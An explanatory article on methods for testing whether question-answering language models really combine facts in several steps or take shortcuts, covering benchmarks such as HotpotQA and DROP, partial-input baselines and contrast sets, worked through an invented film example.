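# Testing whether a language model that gives no explanations really reasons in several steps

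## Why a correct answer does not show how it was reached

In multi-step question answering, a language model has to combine two or more facts or operations, each using the result of an earlier one, to reach an answer. Researchers use this task to measure how well models reason over text, usually by counting how often the model's final answer matches a reference answer written by a person. This count is a fair guide to accuracy but a poor guide to whether the model carried out the steps, because a question that a person would solve in two steps can often be solved in one, and the answer is the same either way.

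Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but others return only an answer. To learn about the steps behind that answer, an evaluator has to change the question or the text and check whether the answer changes as it should.

Much of the early work on this problem concerns text-to-text models, which take text as input and generate new text as output. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such model, T5, which uses this format for every task. A prefix in the input tells the model which task to perform, so the target output for "translate English to German: That is good." is "Das ist gut." For question answering, the model receives a question and a passage of text, called the context, and generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training raises the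 probability that the model assigns to the reference output. If that output is only the name of a city, training rewards a model that finds the city by a crude rule as much as one that works it out.

### A two-step question

Suppose a short text contains two facts about an invented film, *Glass Harbor*:

1. Mara Voss directed *Glass Harbor*.
2. Mara Voss was born in Lindholm.

The question "In which city was the director of *Glass Harbor* born?" is meant to be answered in two steps, or hops. The first goes from the film to its director, Mara Voss, and the second from Voss to her birthplace, Lindholm. Voss is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that links the hops. The two sentences in the text that the intended solution needs are the supporting facts.

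A model could also look at the words "which city", search the text for a city and return the only one there. It would correctly answer "Lindholm" without using Fact 1. It would give the same answer if somebody else had directed the film, or if the text had not mentioned the film at all. A method like this, which reaches the right answer but skips at least one intended step, is a shortcut.

Shortcuts can also come from what a model absorbed in training. With a famous film, a model may have met the title and the director's birthplace together so often that the one calls up the other directly. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on how language models reason in several steps, describe experiments in which models answered through such direct associations and never formed an internal representation of the bridge entity. When the experimenters removed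 these shortcuts, performance fell by nearly a factor of three. The survey also covers experiments in which models did form that representation and used it. Both things happen, then, and a correct answer fits either. (*Glass Harbor* and its director are inventions partly for this reason: no model can have memorised them.)

### Benchmarks and scores

The terms "bridge entity" and "supporting fact" come from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark, or standard set of questions on which researchers compare models. Crowd workers wrote its roughly 113,000 questions and had to make each one require two Wikipedia paragraphs to answer. In the paper's example, the reader must identify Thom Yorke, the bridge entity, to answer when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. Yang and colleagues classified a sample of 100 questions and found that 42% required the reader to identify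 a bridge entity and then answer a question about it. Another 27% compared two things, such as whether two bands had the same number of members, and 15% asked for the one entity that fits several descriptions.

A second benchmark, *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019), focuses more on arithmetic. Its 96,000 questions require operations such as addition, counting or sorting on the contents of a paragraph, and many are about American football games.

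Both benchmarks score answers with two measures that Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, had defined for an earlier and simpler set of questions. Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. It treats the model's answer and the reference as unordered bags of tokens and computes two proportions: precision *P*, the share of the model's tokens that occur in the reference, and recall *R*, the share of the reference's tokens that occur in the model's answer. The score is

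F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

averaged over all questions and usually reported on a scale from 0 to 100.

If the reference answer is "Lindholm", a model that answers "Lindholm" scores 1 on both exact match and F1. A model that answers "the city of Lindholm" fails exact match. Without the article, its answer has three tokens, one of which is in the reference, so *P* is 1/3, *R* is 1 and F1 is 0.5. F1 gives partial credit because people word the same answer differently. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's answers against other people's, they got 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1, and most mismatches were differences like "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough". Partial credit can mislead when answers contain numbers. "14 yards" shares half its tokens with "41 yards" but is wrong, so Dua and colleagues set F1 to 0 whenever the numbers do not match.

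Both measures score only the answer. The model that searched for the only city scores 1 on *Glass Harbor*, as does a model that went through Mara Voss. To score more than the answer, Yang and colleagues had the crowd workers mark the sentences they had relied on and asked models to pick out the same sentences. They combined the two results by multiplying the precisions together and the recalls together before computing F1. Their baseline model scored 58.3 F1 on answers and only 40.9 on this joint measure. But the baseline picked its sentences with a separate classifier, built on the same internal layers as the part that produced the answer. A high joint score would therefore show that a model can find both supporting facts, but not whether its answer depended on both. The joint score also can't be computed for a model that returns only an answer.

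### How often a shortcut is available

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, found that shortcuts were common in the HotpotQA benchmark. In its standard version, each question comes with the two paragraphs the worker used to write it and eight distractors, which a search program picked because they shared words with the question. Min and colleagues built a model that could not link paragraphs. It was based on BERT, a language model from 2018, and read the question with one paragraph at a time. For each paragraph, it produced a possible answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. It then returned the answer from the paragraph with the lowest score. This model reached 67.1 F1, while the best model they listed for comparison reached 69.8 on a separate test set.

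They then looked at why this worked. Their examples come from a real benchmark and resemble the *Glass Harbor* case. One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a certain nature reserve in the Congo protects. The reader is meant to get from the reserve to the bonobo, and then to its old name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, and it contains the old name. Another question asks which government position was held by the woman who played a particular part in the film *Kiss and Tell*. Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held any government position, so a reader can ignore the film and still answer correctly.

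Min and colleagues sorted 100 of the bridge questions by hand and judged that 27 needed both hops. In 35, the distractors were too weak, mostly because they contained no other possible answer of the right type. In 26, part of the question was redundant (if a company has only one founder, the question doesn't need to describe the founder further). Another 8 were one-step questions to begin with, and the other 4 had faulty or ambiguous answers. People also did nearly as well without all the evidence. On a sample of 200 bridge questions, graduate students who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.4 F1, and a different group who saw only nine, without one of the two necessary paragraphs, scored 82.1.

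In perhaps their most telling experiment, they cut every question down to five tokens, starting from the question word. The *Glass Harbor* question would become "which city was the director", which mentions neither the film nor the director's birth. The one-paragraph model still scored 52.1 F1 on these shortened questions, because a phrase like "which city" is often enough to identify the answer by its type.

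Yang and colleagues had estimated that only about 6% of their questions needed just one paragraph. Their sample differed in including comparison questions, but much of the gap probably comes from what each group judged. Yang and colleagues considered each question with the two paragraphs it was based on, while Min and colleagues also checked whether anything in the eight distractors competed with the right answer. On the second view, whether a question needs several steps depends on the text that comes with it, not just on its wording. The question about Mara Voss, for example, is much harder to shortcut when the text names several directors and their birthplaces.

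These numbers show that a model could score in the high sixties without being able to connect two paragraphs, but other models with similar scores may still have connected them. A model may carry out both hops on a question that needed only one, and it will give the same answer, "Lindholm".

### The admission in TeaBReaC

One response is to train models on material where shortcuts fail. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022) observed in *Teaching Broad Reasoning Skills for Multi-Step QA by Generating Hard Contexts* that the texts in existing benchmarks let models skip reasoning steps. For example, a DROP-style question may ask from what yard-line the player Shayne Graham kicked two field goals. If the text mentions no other player's field goals, a model can answer without using his name. They built TeaBReaC, a set of 525,000 multi-step questions covering about 900 patterns of reasoning.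 For each question, a program wrote an artificial text designed so that skipping a step should lead to a wrong answer. They trained several versions of T5 and of BART, another text-to-text model, first on TeaBReaC and then on existing benchmarks including DROP, and the scores went up.

The authors write in the paper's limitations section that they were "unable to check" whether the trained models were performing the required reasoning, because models of this kind give no explanations. They therefore stop short of concluding that the models had learned to reason in steps, and offer only "indirect empirical evidence" from contrast sets, which are test items grouped with slightly edited versions that usually have a different correct answer.

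The admission carries some weight because Trivedi and colleagues were unusually well placed to find out. They had designed the training material and had the intended steps of each question in the form of a small computer program. They also had the models on their own machines. An observer can see the inputs and outputs of a black-box model but not its internal computation. T5 was a black box only in a loose sense, since Raffel and colleagues had released it for anyone to download and inspect. Even so, Trivedi and colleagues could not determine from the answers alone whether the models had reasoned in several steps. The design of the training data could not settle the question either, because a model trained on texts without shortcuts may still take one when a later text offers it.

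### Who has this problem in 2026

T5 and BART are old models, and most leading models now produce reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. But two groups of users are still in much the same position as Trivedi and colleagues.

The first group uses models that answer directly, usually for speed or cost. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, describes a "none" setting and lists voice applications, fast information retrieval and classification among its common uses. OpenAI's migration guide for the GPT-5.6 family lists the same setting. Anthropic and Google allow something similar on some of their models, but an evaluator who wants direct answers should check the documentation for the exact model. Google warns that the "minimal" setting on certain Gemini models does not guarantee that the model skips reasoning. Users cannot switch reasoning off on Claude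 Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*.

The second group consists of users of closed models that reason in writing but whose providers withhold the text. Anthropic never returns the raw chain of thought, only a summary written by a different model, and its newer models omit even the summary unless the user asks for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and provides summaries on request, and Google provides only summaries. Someone who asks one of these models the *Glass Harbor* question gets "Lindholm" and perhaps a paraphrase of the model's reasoning. Customers of a closed model can only ask it more questions, whereas Trivedi and colleagues could have inspected the internals of theirs.

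## Stating the claim to be tested and the shortcuts that could mimic it

The claim that a model "really performs the steps" can mean at least three things, and no single test addresses all of them. An evaluator has to decide which meaning to examine before choosing a test.

The weakest version of the claim, the dependence claim, is that the answer depends on the evidence for every step. For *Glass Harbor*, it holds if the model answers "Lindholm" when it has both facts and stops doing so when either is missing. Evidence deletion tests this directly by removing one supporting fact at a time. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two senses in which a step can be necessary. A step is conceptually necessary if the answer cannot be derived from the text without that step's evidence. It is behaviourally necessary for a particular model if the model answers correctly with the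 evidence and incorrectly without it. For the model that returns the only city in the text, Fact 1 (the director) is conceptually but not behaviourally necessary. Deleting Fact 2 leaves no city to return, so an evaluator who tried only that deletion would not discover that the model can answer without Fact 1.

A stronger version of the claim is that the model combines the intermediate results as the question requires. Imagine a model that returns the first city in the text, provided the text also mentions *Glass Harbor*. It needs both facts, so it passes both deletion tests. But if Fact 1 named a different director, Ivo Brandt, and a third sentence gave Brandt's birthplace as Carrow, the model would still answer "Lindholm". It satisfies the dependence claim but fails the combination claim. For a model to count as combining facts, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop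 QA in DIRE Condition?*, require at least that information from one supporting fact affects how the model selects and uses the others. They call a failure to do this disconnected reasoning. Contrast sets test the combination claim by changing the facts so that the right answer changes, and distractor chains test it by adding a complete but wrong route to another answer. Asking the sub-questions separately helps to locate a failure.

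The strongest version, the internal claim, is that the model forms some representation of Mara Voss and uses it to reach "Lindholm". The claim includes use because Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which LLaMA-2 models reliably recalled a bridge entity but often failed to apply it to the next hop. A model could also pass many tests that edit the text without identifying a director. It could find the sentence about the film, look for the other sentence that shares the most words with it, and return the city there. Whether that counts as reasoning in steps is partly a matter of definition, but it doesn't satisfy the internal claim. Only tests that read or alter a model's internal activations bear on this claim. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their deletion tests show whether a correct answer survives, not whether the model internally used the hop. Combination is the strongest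 claim that someone who can only send questions to a model can test.

### Withholding part of the input

A partial-input baseline is an easy way to look for shortcuts. The evaluator withholds something that the intended solution needs and counts how often a model still answers correctly. What to withhold depends on the shortcut.

If a single passage might be enough to answer a question, the baseline should read one passage at a time. Min and colleagues tested such a model on HotpotQA, and its scores on comparison questions varied in a way that a single average would hide. About 45% of these questions required facts about both things being compared, such as which of two authors was born first, and the model scored 54.5 F1 on them, close to chance. Another 17% could be answered from one paragraph ("Which writer was from England, Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers?"), and the model scored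 70.5 F1 on those.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, ran a similar experiment with single sentences. Their model scored each sentence against the question without seeing the others, then picked the one most likely to contain the answer. It picked correctly for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with about 5% for random picking. On WikiHop, a multiple-choice benchmark that also draws on several Wikipedia documents, it picked correctly for 66.1%, compared with about 7%. These figures are not comparable with F1 scores, because finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer. One of their examples, which asks in what city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office, shows why the method works. The reader is meant to go from the family to the Oberoi Group and then to Delhi, but the sentence about Delhi already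 contains the words "hotel company" and "head office".

Chen and Durrett also tried withholding the text. On WikiHop, a model that saw only the question and the candidate answers got 59.7%, while three published systems that read the documents got between 56.0% and 64.8%. For HotpotQA, they made a multiple-choice version by adding nine entities from the documents to each correct answer. The model without text got 68.0%, and two models with text got 68.8% and 70.0%. Answer type probably explains part of this. In one WikiHop question about a person's employer, only one candidate was an organisation. The HotpotQA version may also have been easier to guess than a carefully written test, because the wrong answers were chosen at random. Still, anyone who uses multiple choice should run this baseline, since the candidates can contain clues to the answer.

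*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) found a language model guessing by answer type even with no candidate answers to choose from. The model correctly named the county containing Mark Dismore's birthplace from a paragraph that described the city of Greenfield as the seat of Hancock County. When it was asked for the birthplace itself, it replied that the question was unanswerable.

To isolate this kind of guess, an evaluator can keep the form of the question and remove its content. Min and colleagues did so by cutting questions to five tokens, leaving only fragments. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) used a gentler edit in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*. In one of their prompts, the model has to complete a sentence by naming the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. They replaced her name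 with "the person". If a model still answered "United States", they treated its original answer as a possible guess and excluded it. For *Glass Harbor*, an evaluator would leave the text as it is and ask, "In which city was the director of the film born?" This method requires no training, so it works on a black-box model.

Baselines that do involve training can also mislead, because a low score does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. Min and colleagues tried to remove the shortcuts in HotpotQA by choosing harder distractors, the paragraphs that their one-paragraph model found most likely to contain an answer. The model's score fell from 67.1 to 46.8 F1, but recovered to 60.1 when they retrained it on questions with such distractors. When they restricted the distractors to the same type of entity as the right paragraph, the model scored 40.7 before retraining and 58.4 after. The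 changes had made the shortcuts harder to find but had not removed them.

### Recall from training data

When a model has no candidate answers to choose from, its score without the text mostly reflects what it remembers. In another example from Yun and colleagues, a model given no text correctly named the founder of the company that distributed the film *UHF*.

Kim, Park and Han (2026) measured how common recall is in *Hi-Q* by giving models 1,000 questions without any supporting text. The questions came from MuSiQue, a benchmark that builds multi-step questions out of connected one-step questions. GPT-4o-mini gave exactly the reference answer to 13.1% of them and GPT-5 to 25.0%. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o-mini scored 29.4%. When they used GPT-5 in a system that searches for evidence, it often supplied bridge entities that the search had never found. Recall therefore becomes a more serious rival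 explanation as models improve, and an evaluator should measure it on the model under test rather than rely on a figure for an older one.

Some benchmarks now remove questions that models can answer without the text. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents use memory, had three models attempt all 1,604 questions without the text and told them to abstain if unsure. It then removed the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two of the models got right.

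A model that answers correctly without the text didn't need it, but it may still have reasoned in steps, first remembering who distributed *UHF* and then who founded that company. The shortcut would be a direct association between the film and the founder. To rule out such associations in their test of two-step reasoning from memory, Yang, Kassner and colleagues kept only questions whose starting entity and answer never appeared together in a collection of about 4.8 billion documents. In an older set of questions about celebrities, 85% of the pairs they checked appeared together in a public training corpus. For closed models, searching for such pairs is only an approximate check, because outsiders can't search their training data.

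Changing the facts is a more direct remedy. Yun and colleagues kept the questions from MuSiQue but rewrote the supporting paragraphs so that every intermediate and final answer was fictional. Neither of the two models they tested without these paragraphs got any answer exactly right. With the paragraphs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's exact-match score fell from 59.1% on the original facts to 50.9% on the fictional ones. Some of that drop presumably occurred because recall no longer helped. But the questions still named real people and films, so the model may also have given the true answer from memory instead of the fictional one in the text.

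Inventing the entities in the question as well avoids this conflict. Tao and colleagues did this for 73 MuSiQue questions and tested three current models on them. Average accuracy fell only slightly, from 94.9% to 93.0%, but the share of deletions of one step's evidence that made a model lose its correct answer rose from 23.3% to 57.9%. They had also split some facts into several pieces, so recall may not account for the whole change. Still, the increase suggests that the models had often relied on memory when evidence was missing from the original questions. Even with invented entities, the models still answered correctly after about four deletions in ten, so other shortcuts must have remained.

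### An available shortcut need not be a used one

If a baseline model trained on only part of the input succeeds, a shortcut exists, but a model given the whole input may not use it. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. The baseline is a different model from the one under test. If the evaluator instead gives the tested model only part of the input, its behaviour may be due to the input being unlike anything it was trained for.

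Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, examined the question in natural language inference, where a model decides whether a premise makes a hypothesis true, false or neither. On one standard dataset, a model that saw only the hypothesis was right 70% of the time, because the wording of many hypotheses revealed the label. They selected examples that simple hypothesis-only models could solve and edited the context to change the correct label. For instance, they moved a girl with an ox from a green field to the Sahara, so that the hypothesis that she was riding in a desert became true.

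They then tested a model trained on full inputs from the same flawed data. Across 600 edited examples, it gave the new label 75% to 90% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of edit, and 42% of the time for the eighth, which changed the label from "neither" to "true". They conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs", meaning that they show a model might be ignoring the context but don't prove that it is.

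Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, similarly found that many of the 12 language models they tested could beat random guessing on multiple-choice questions when given only the choices. To see whether this explained the models' rankings, they built a contrast set of 820 questions from six commonsense benchmarks. The questions come in pairs with the same two choices but different right answers, so a model that ignores the question can do no better than chance. In one pair, the first question asks what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, the second asks what increases moisture, and the choices for both are "the sun" and "rain".

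Balepur and Rudinger compared the models' ranking on this set with their ranking on the original questions, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. They found no sign that the models relied on the choices alone when they also had the question. But the ranking would also have stayed the same if all 12 models had relied on the shortcut to a similar degree. The result is therefore stronger evidence that no model owed its high rank to the shortcut than that no model used it. An evaluator with only one model to test should look at its score on the pairs instead.

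A model that answers correctly from the choices alone may be inferring the missing question rather than using a shallow trick. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found that 12 newer models all beat chance without the question, with GPT-5 reaching 55.7% on a set of school science questions. In their written reasoning, models often tried to work out the missing question. When they did this on the science questions and answered correctly, their guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time, against 9% when they answered incorrectly. Balepur et al. acknowledge that this is weak evidence, because written reasoning may not reflect what produced an answer. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding faults in multiple-choice tests, already separates shortcuts from inferring the question. It flags a shortcut only if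 models answer correctly from the choices alone and the question they infer is not the real one.

Other results show that models' use of shortcuts varies with the task. In *SenseMath* (2026), models that reasoned in writing took an available arithmetic shortcut in 20% to 39% of responses on four-digit problems and 37% to 59% on sixteen-digit problems. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), models trained on artificial arithmetic problems skipped steps more often when a number in the problem was a clue to the solution.

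Elazar and colleagues also found that reliance depended mainly on the data. Their test replaces one part of the input with the same part of another, randomly chosen example and checks whether the model's answer changes. For *Glass Harbor*, this would mean asking the question with an unrelated text, and the model should reply that the text doesn't contain the answer. As they added more worked examples to GPT-3's prompt, its accuracy rose, but it became less sensitive to these replacements. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model does or doesn't use a shortcut, and have to test it on the full input with something changed.

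### Claims and tests for *Glass Harbor*

The table pairs each claim with a shortcut that could produce "Lindholm" from the original two facts, and gives a change that would tell them apart.

| Claim | Rival shortcut | Test | Answer if the model uses the shortcut | Answer if the claim holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Return the only city in the text | Delete Fact 1 | "Lindholm" | The text doesn't say |
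| Dependence | Recall the birthplace from training (possible only if the film were real) | Change the birthplace in Fact 2 to Carrow | "Lindholm" | "Carrow" |
| Combination | Return the first city if the text mentions the film | Make Ivo Brandt the director in Fact 1, and add after Fact 2 that Brandt was born in Carrow | "Lindholm" | "Carrow" |
| Combination | Return the birthplace of the first director in the text | Add, before Fact 1, that Brandt directed another film and was born in Carrow | "Carrow" | "Lindholm" |
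| Internal steps | Return the city from the sentence that shares the most words with the one about the film | Add Brandt's birthplace to the text, then replace the model's internal representation of Voss with that of Brandt | "Lindholm" | "Carrow" |

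## Building a contrast set: small edits that should change the answer

Naming a different director for *Glass Harbor* and checking whether the answer moves to another city is a very small contrast set. Trivedi and colleagues relied on this kind of test for their indirect evidence about TeaBReaC. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed the method in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* as a remedy for accidental patterns in benchmarks. In DROP, for example, the most common answer to "How many" questions is 2, and questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the paragraph. The training and test questions share these patterns, so a model that learns the patterns does well on both. Gardner and colleagues thought it was probably impossible to write a benchmark without such patterns, so they suggested making small edits to existing test questions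 that keep the pattern but change the right answer.

### Definition

Let *x* be a test item (a question together with its text) and *y* its correct answer. Let *d*(*x*, *x*′) measure how much another item *x*′ differs from *x*. The items close to *x*, each with its own correct answer *y*′, form the set

{(*x*′, *y*′) : *d*(*x*, *x*′) < ε},

where ε is some small distance. A contrast set *C*(*x*) is any sample from this set, usually chosen so that *y*′ differs from *y*. In practice nobody computes *d*. Gardner and colleagues leave it to experts to judge whether an edit is small.

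A model passes a contrast set if its answer *ŷ*(*x*′) equals *y*′ for every item in *C*(*x*). In their experiments, the set includes the original item. Contrast consistency is the share of sets that the model passes:

consistency = (number of sets with *ŷ*(*x*′) = *y*′ for every item) / (number of sets).

One wrong answer fails the whole set, so consistency is usually well below average accuracy.

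Contrast sets are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are also slightly altered test items. An adversarial example changes the model's answer without changing the right answer, so it reveals that the model reacts to something irrelevant. The edits in a contrast set do change the right answer, so a model that keeps its old answer has ignored something relevant. Skipping a hop is a failure of this kind, because the model ignores a fact that should have affected its answer.

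### Writing the edits by hand

The evaluator begins by sampling items from the test set and listing the abilities the benchmark should measure. Gardner and colleagues recommend that the benchmark's creators do this and write the edits themselves, because they know best what each question should require. They advise against watching a model's answers while editing, because the edits then start to target that one model's weaknesses. It is acceptable to try a few edits on a model beforehand to see which abilities deserve attention.

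For DROP, they made three kinds of edit:

- **Added steps.** Many of the football questions already needed several operations, such as finding the difference in yards between a team's first and last touchdowns. The editors gave questions about wars and census results similar extra steps.
- **Inverted meaning.** They changed "shortest" to "longest" or "later" to "earlier", or turned "How many countries" into "Which countries".
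- **Reordered events.** When a question asked which of two events came first, they changed the order of the events in the question or the passage, or swapped the dates.

After each edit, someone has to work out the new correct answer. People who did not write the edits should then answer the edited questions, because whoever wrote an edit knows what it was supposed to do and will easily miss another way to interpret the question.

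For most benchmarks, each edited item took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand. DROP was near the low end of that range, with three people writing and checking 947 items, grouped into 623 sets, in about 16 hours. Grammatical parsing took 10 to 15 minutes an item, mainly because few sentences allowed the required edit and the editors had to redo part of the grammatical analysis.

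Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten benchmarks and tested one strong model of the time on each. Every model did worse on the edited items. On DROP, the score fell from 79.9 to 54.2 F1, and consistency was 39.0% (they counted a text answer as correct if its F1 was above 0.8). The smallest drop, from 90.3% to 85.7%, was on a benchmark about whether an argument supports or opposes a claim.

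The edited questions might have been harder than the originals. To check, the researchers answered at least 100 original items and their edited versions from each of four benchmarks, using only edits that someone else had written. Their scores were lower on the edited versions by 0.4, 1.2 and 3.0 points on three benchmarks, and by 6.8 points on QUOREF, which tests what names and pronouns refer to. The models lost between 4.6 and 15.2 points on the same four benchmarks, so difficulty explains only part of the models' drop.

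DROP was not among the four, which matters because one of its edits deliberately added steps. A breakdown of 100 edited DROP items gives some evidence that the extra work was not the main problem, since the model scored higher on items with added steps (67.5 F1) than on those with inverted meaning (53.2) or reordered events (47.3). However, the reordered group had only 25 items, and the breakdown doesn't give the model's scores on the matching originals.

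### A contrast set for *Glass Harbor*

A contrast set needs more than the two original facts, because if the evaluator changes the director in Fact 1 to Ivo Ferrand, the text no longer contains the answer. The evaluator should therefore first add a third fact, that Ivo Ferrand was born in Tarn, and ask the original question again. The answer should still be "Lindholm". If the model now gives a different answer, the added sentence caused the error, and the evaluator knows this before editing Fact 1.

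With Ferrand's birthplace in the text, changing Fact 1 to "Ivo Ferrand directed *Glass Harbor*" should change the answer to "Tarn". Only the director's name differs between the two versions. Swapping the birthplaces as well gives four items:

| Director in Fact 1 | Voss born in (Fact 2) | Ferrand born in (Fact 3) | Right answer | Answer of a model that returns the first city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
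| Voss | Lindholm | Tarn | Lindholm | Lindholm |
| Ferrand | Lindholm | Tarn | Tarn | Lindholm |
| Voss | Tarn | Lindholm | Tarn | Tarn |
| Ferrand | Tarn | Lindholm | Lindholm | Tarn |

A model that returns the first city gets two of the four right, as does a model that always answers "Lindholm", so both fail the set. Across many films tested this way, both would have 50% accuracy and zero consistency.

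The evaluator should send each item in a fresh conversation, so that the model can't compare the versions. Even then, a model that only matches words between sentences, without identifying a director, would get all four right. Gardner and colleagues accept this limit, writing that contrast sets can show that a model lacks an ability but cannot confirm that it has one.

### Generating edits from a decomposition

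Handwritten edits cost time, and their authors tend to think of the same few kinds. Geva, Wolfson and Berant (2021), in *Break, Perturb, Build*, automated the process for questions that need several steps. Their program edits a question decomposition, a written list of the steps, rather than the question itself. It works in four stages:

1. A BART model, trained on about 23,800 pairs of questions and decompositions, splits the question into steps. "Which gallery was founded first, Hughes-Donahue Gallery or Art Euphoric?" becomes (1) when was Hughes-Donahue Gallery founded; (2) when was Art Euphoric founded; (3) which was first of #1 and #2.
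2. A rule alters one step. Here it might change step 3 to "the difference of #1 and #2".
3. A second BART model turns the altered steps back into a question, which now asks how many years after one gallery the other opened.
4. The program computes the new answer.

The last stage is the hardest, because a test item is useless without a correct answer. For some rules the new answer follows directly from the old one. Otherwise, the program answers the altered decomposition step by step, using a separate question-answering model to look things up in the text and doing the arithmetic and comparisons itself. There are six rules:

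| Rule | Example | How the program finds the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Add a yes/no comparison | "How many interceptions did Matt Hasselbeck throw?" becomes a question about whether he threw fewer than 23 | Compare the old answer with the number |
| Change the type of the last step | Which gallery opened first becomes how many years apart they opened | Answer each step |
| Swap addition and subtraction | How many more people speak Hindi than Kannada becomes how many speak either | Find the only two numbers in the text that give the old answer, then apply the opposite operation |
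| Replace "both" with "neither" | Whether two plant groups both include tree-like plants becomes whether neither does | If the old answer was "yes", the new one is "no" |
| Reverse a comparison | Which group is smaller becomes which is larger | Return the other candidate |
| Remove a step | The adult population excluding seniors becomes the adult population | Answer the remaining steps |

The rule for "neither" works only when the original answer is "yes". If two plant groups do not both include tree-like plants, one of them still might, so the program can't derive the new answer. Sometimes the program can't find an exact answer but can still limit it. For example, if a question about the difference between two non-negative numbers becomes one about their sum, the answer must not get smaller. A model whose answers break such a constraint has made a mistake, even if nobody knows the right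 answer.

For *Glass Harbor*, the decomposition is (1) the director of *Glass Harbor* and (2) the city where #1 was born. Removing the second step leaves "Who directed *Glass Harbor*?" None of the six rules would replace Voss with Ferrand, because they change only the question. An evaluator still has to edit the text to test whether the model uses Fact 1.

Geva and colleagues generated about 61,000 items from DROP, 8,500 from HotpotQA and 2,500 from IIRC, a benchmark whose questions need information from linked articles. The models they tested scored 13 to 36 F1 points lower on these items than on the original questions. TASE, a model specialised for DROP, fell from 83.5 to 54.8 and had a consistency of 35.7%.

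Training TASE on generated items as well raised its consistency by 13 points. But its score on the handwritten DROP items from Gardner and colleagues rose only from 60.4 to 61.1 F1. The retrained model had apparently learned to handle little beyond the program's edits. An evaluator should therefore find out whether a model's developers trained it on the kind of edit in the test, and preferably include some edits of a different kind.

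### Faulty edits

When a model fails an edited item, the edit may be at fault, most obviously because the item's label is wrong. Geva and colleagues had three crowd workers check each item in a sample, and a majority approved 85% of the items from DROP, 89% from HotpotQA and 90% from IIRC. Validity varied widely between editing rules. On DROP, 97% of the added yes/no comparisons were valid, but only 55% of the items with a changed last step were.

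TASE scored 65.9 F1 on the checked DROP items and 57.3 on a random sample with the same mix of edits, so faulty items had lowered its score by about nine points. Even on the checked items, it scored well below its 83.5 on the original questions. Wrong labels do more damage to consistency, because a model that answers every question correctly still fails any set that contains one. Checking is fairly quick, at a median of 31 seconds an item, and an evaluator can also drop the rules that produce the most errors.

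An edit can also leave the question ambiguous. In one QUOREF item, the secret agent Matt Helm has to stop the sinister Tung-Tze, "armed with spy gadgets", and the question is who has the gadgets. The editor changed the phrase to "even though he is armed with spy gadgets", presumably to move the answer from Helm to Tung-Tze. But "he" could be either man, and the original isn't much clearer. Items like this may partly explain why people's scores fell most on QUOREF. The *Glass Harbor* question would also become ambiguous if the evaluator added the sentence about Ferrand directing the film without removing the one about Voss. The film would then have two directors, and either city would be a reasonable answer.

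Unfamiliar answer formats are harder to notice, because the item itself is sound. Geva and colleagues tested UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained on many question-answering benchmarks, before and after further training on DROP. The extra training raised its F1 score on DROP from 28.2 to 33.9 but lowered its score on the generated items from 34.9 to 8.1. About 92% of those items were yes/no comparisons, and DROP has no yes/no questions. On the checked items, of which only about a fifth were yes/no comparisons, the retrained model scored 28.4. Most of the decline therefore probably came from the format rather than from weaker reasoning. For the same reason, Geva and colleagues left out these comparisons when they tested TASE on DROP. Before blaming a model's reasoning, an evaluator can ask it a few one-step questions in the new format.

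Evaluators can now have a language model write the edits, but the same faults can occur. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, checked each generated item before using it. Edits meant to preserve the answer had to keep all the original numbers, and for most kinds of edit a language model had to confirm that the meaning had not changed. If an edit was meant to make a question unanswerable, a model had to confirm that the question had no answer. Automated checking is quick, but the checking model may misread an item in the same way as the model that wrote it, so it is still worth having people check a sample.

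### New numbers in mathematics problems

Mathematics problems are easier to edit, because a formula gives the new answer. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school word problems, into templates. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. For a 70-minute call, the same method gives $36. A model that has memorized the published solution would still give $31.

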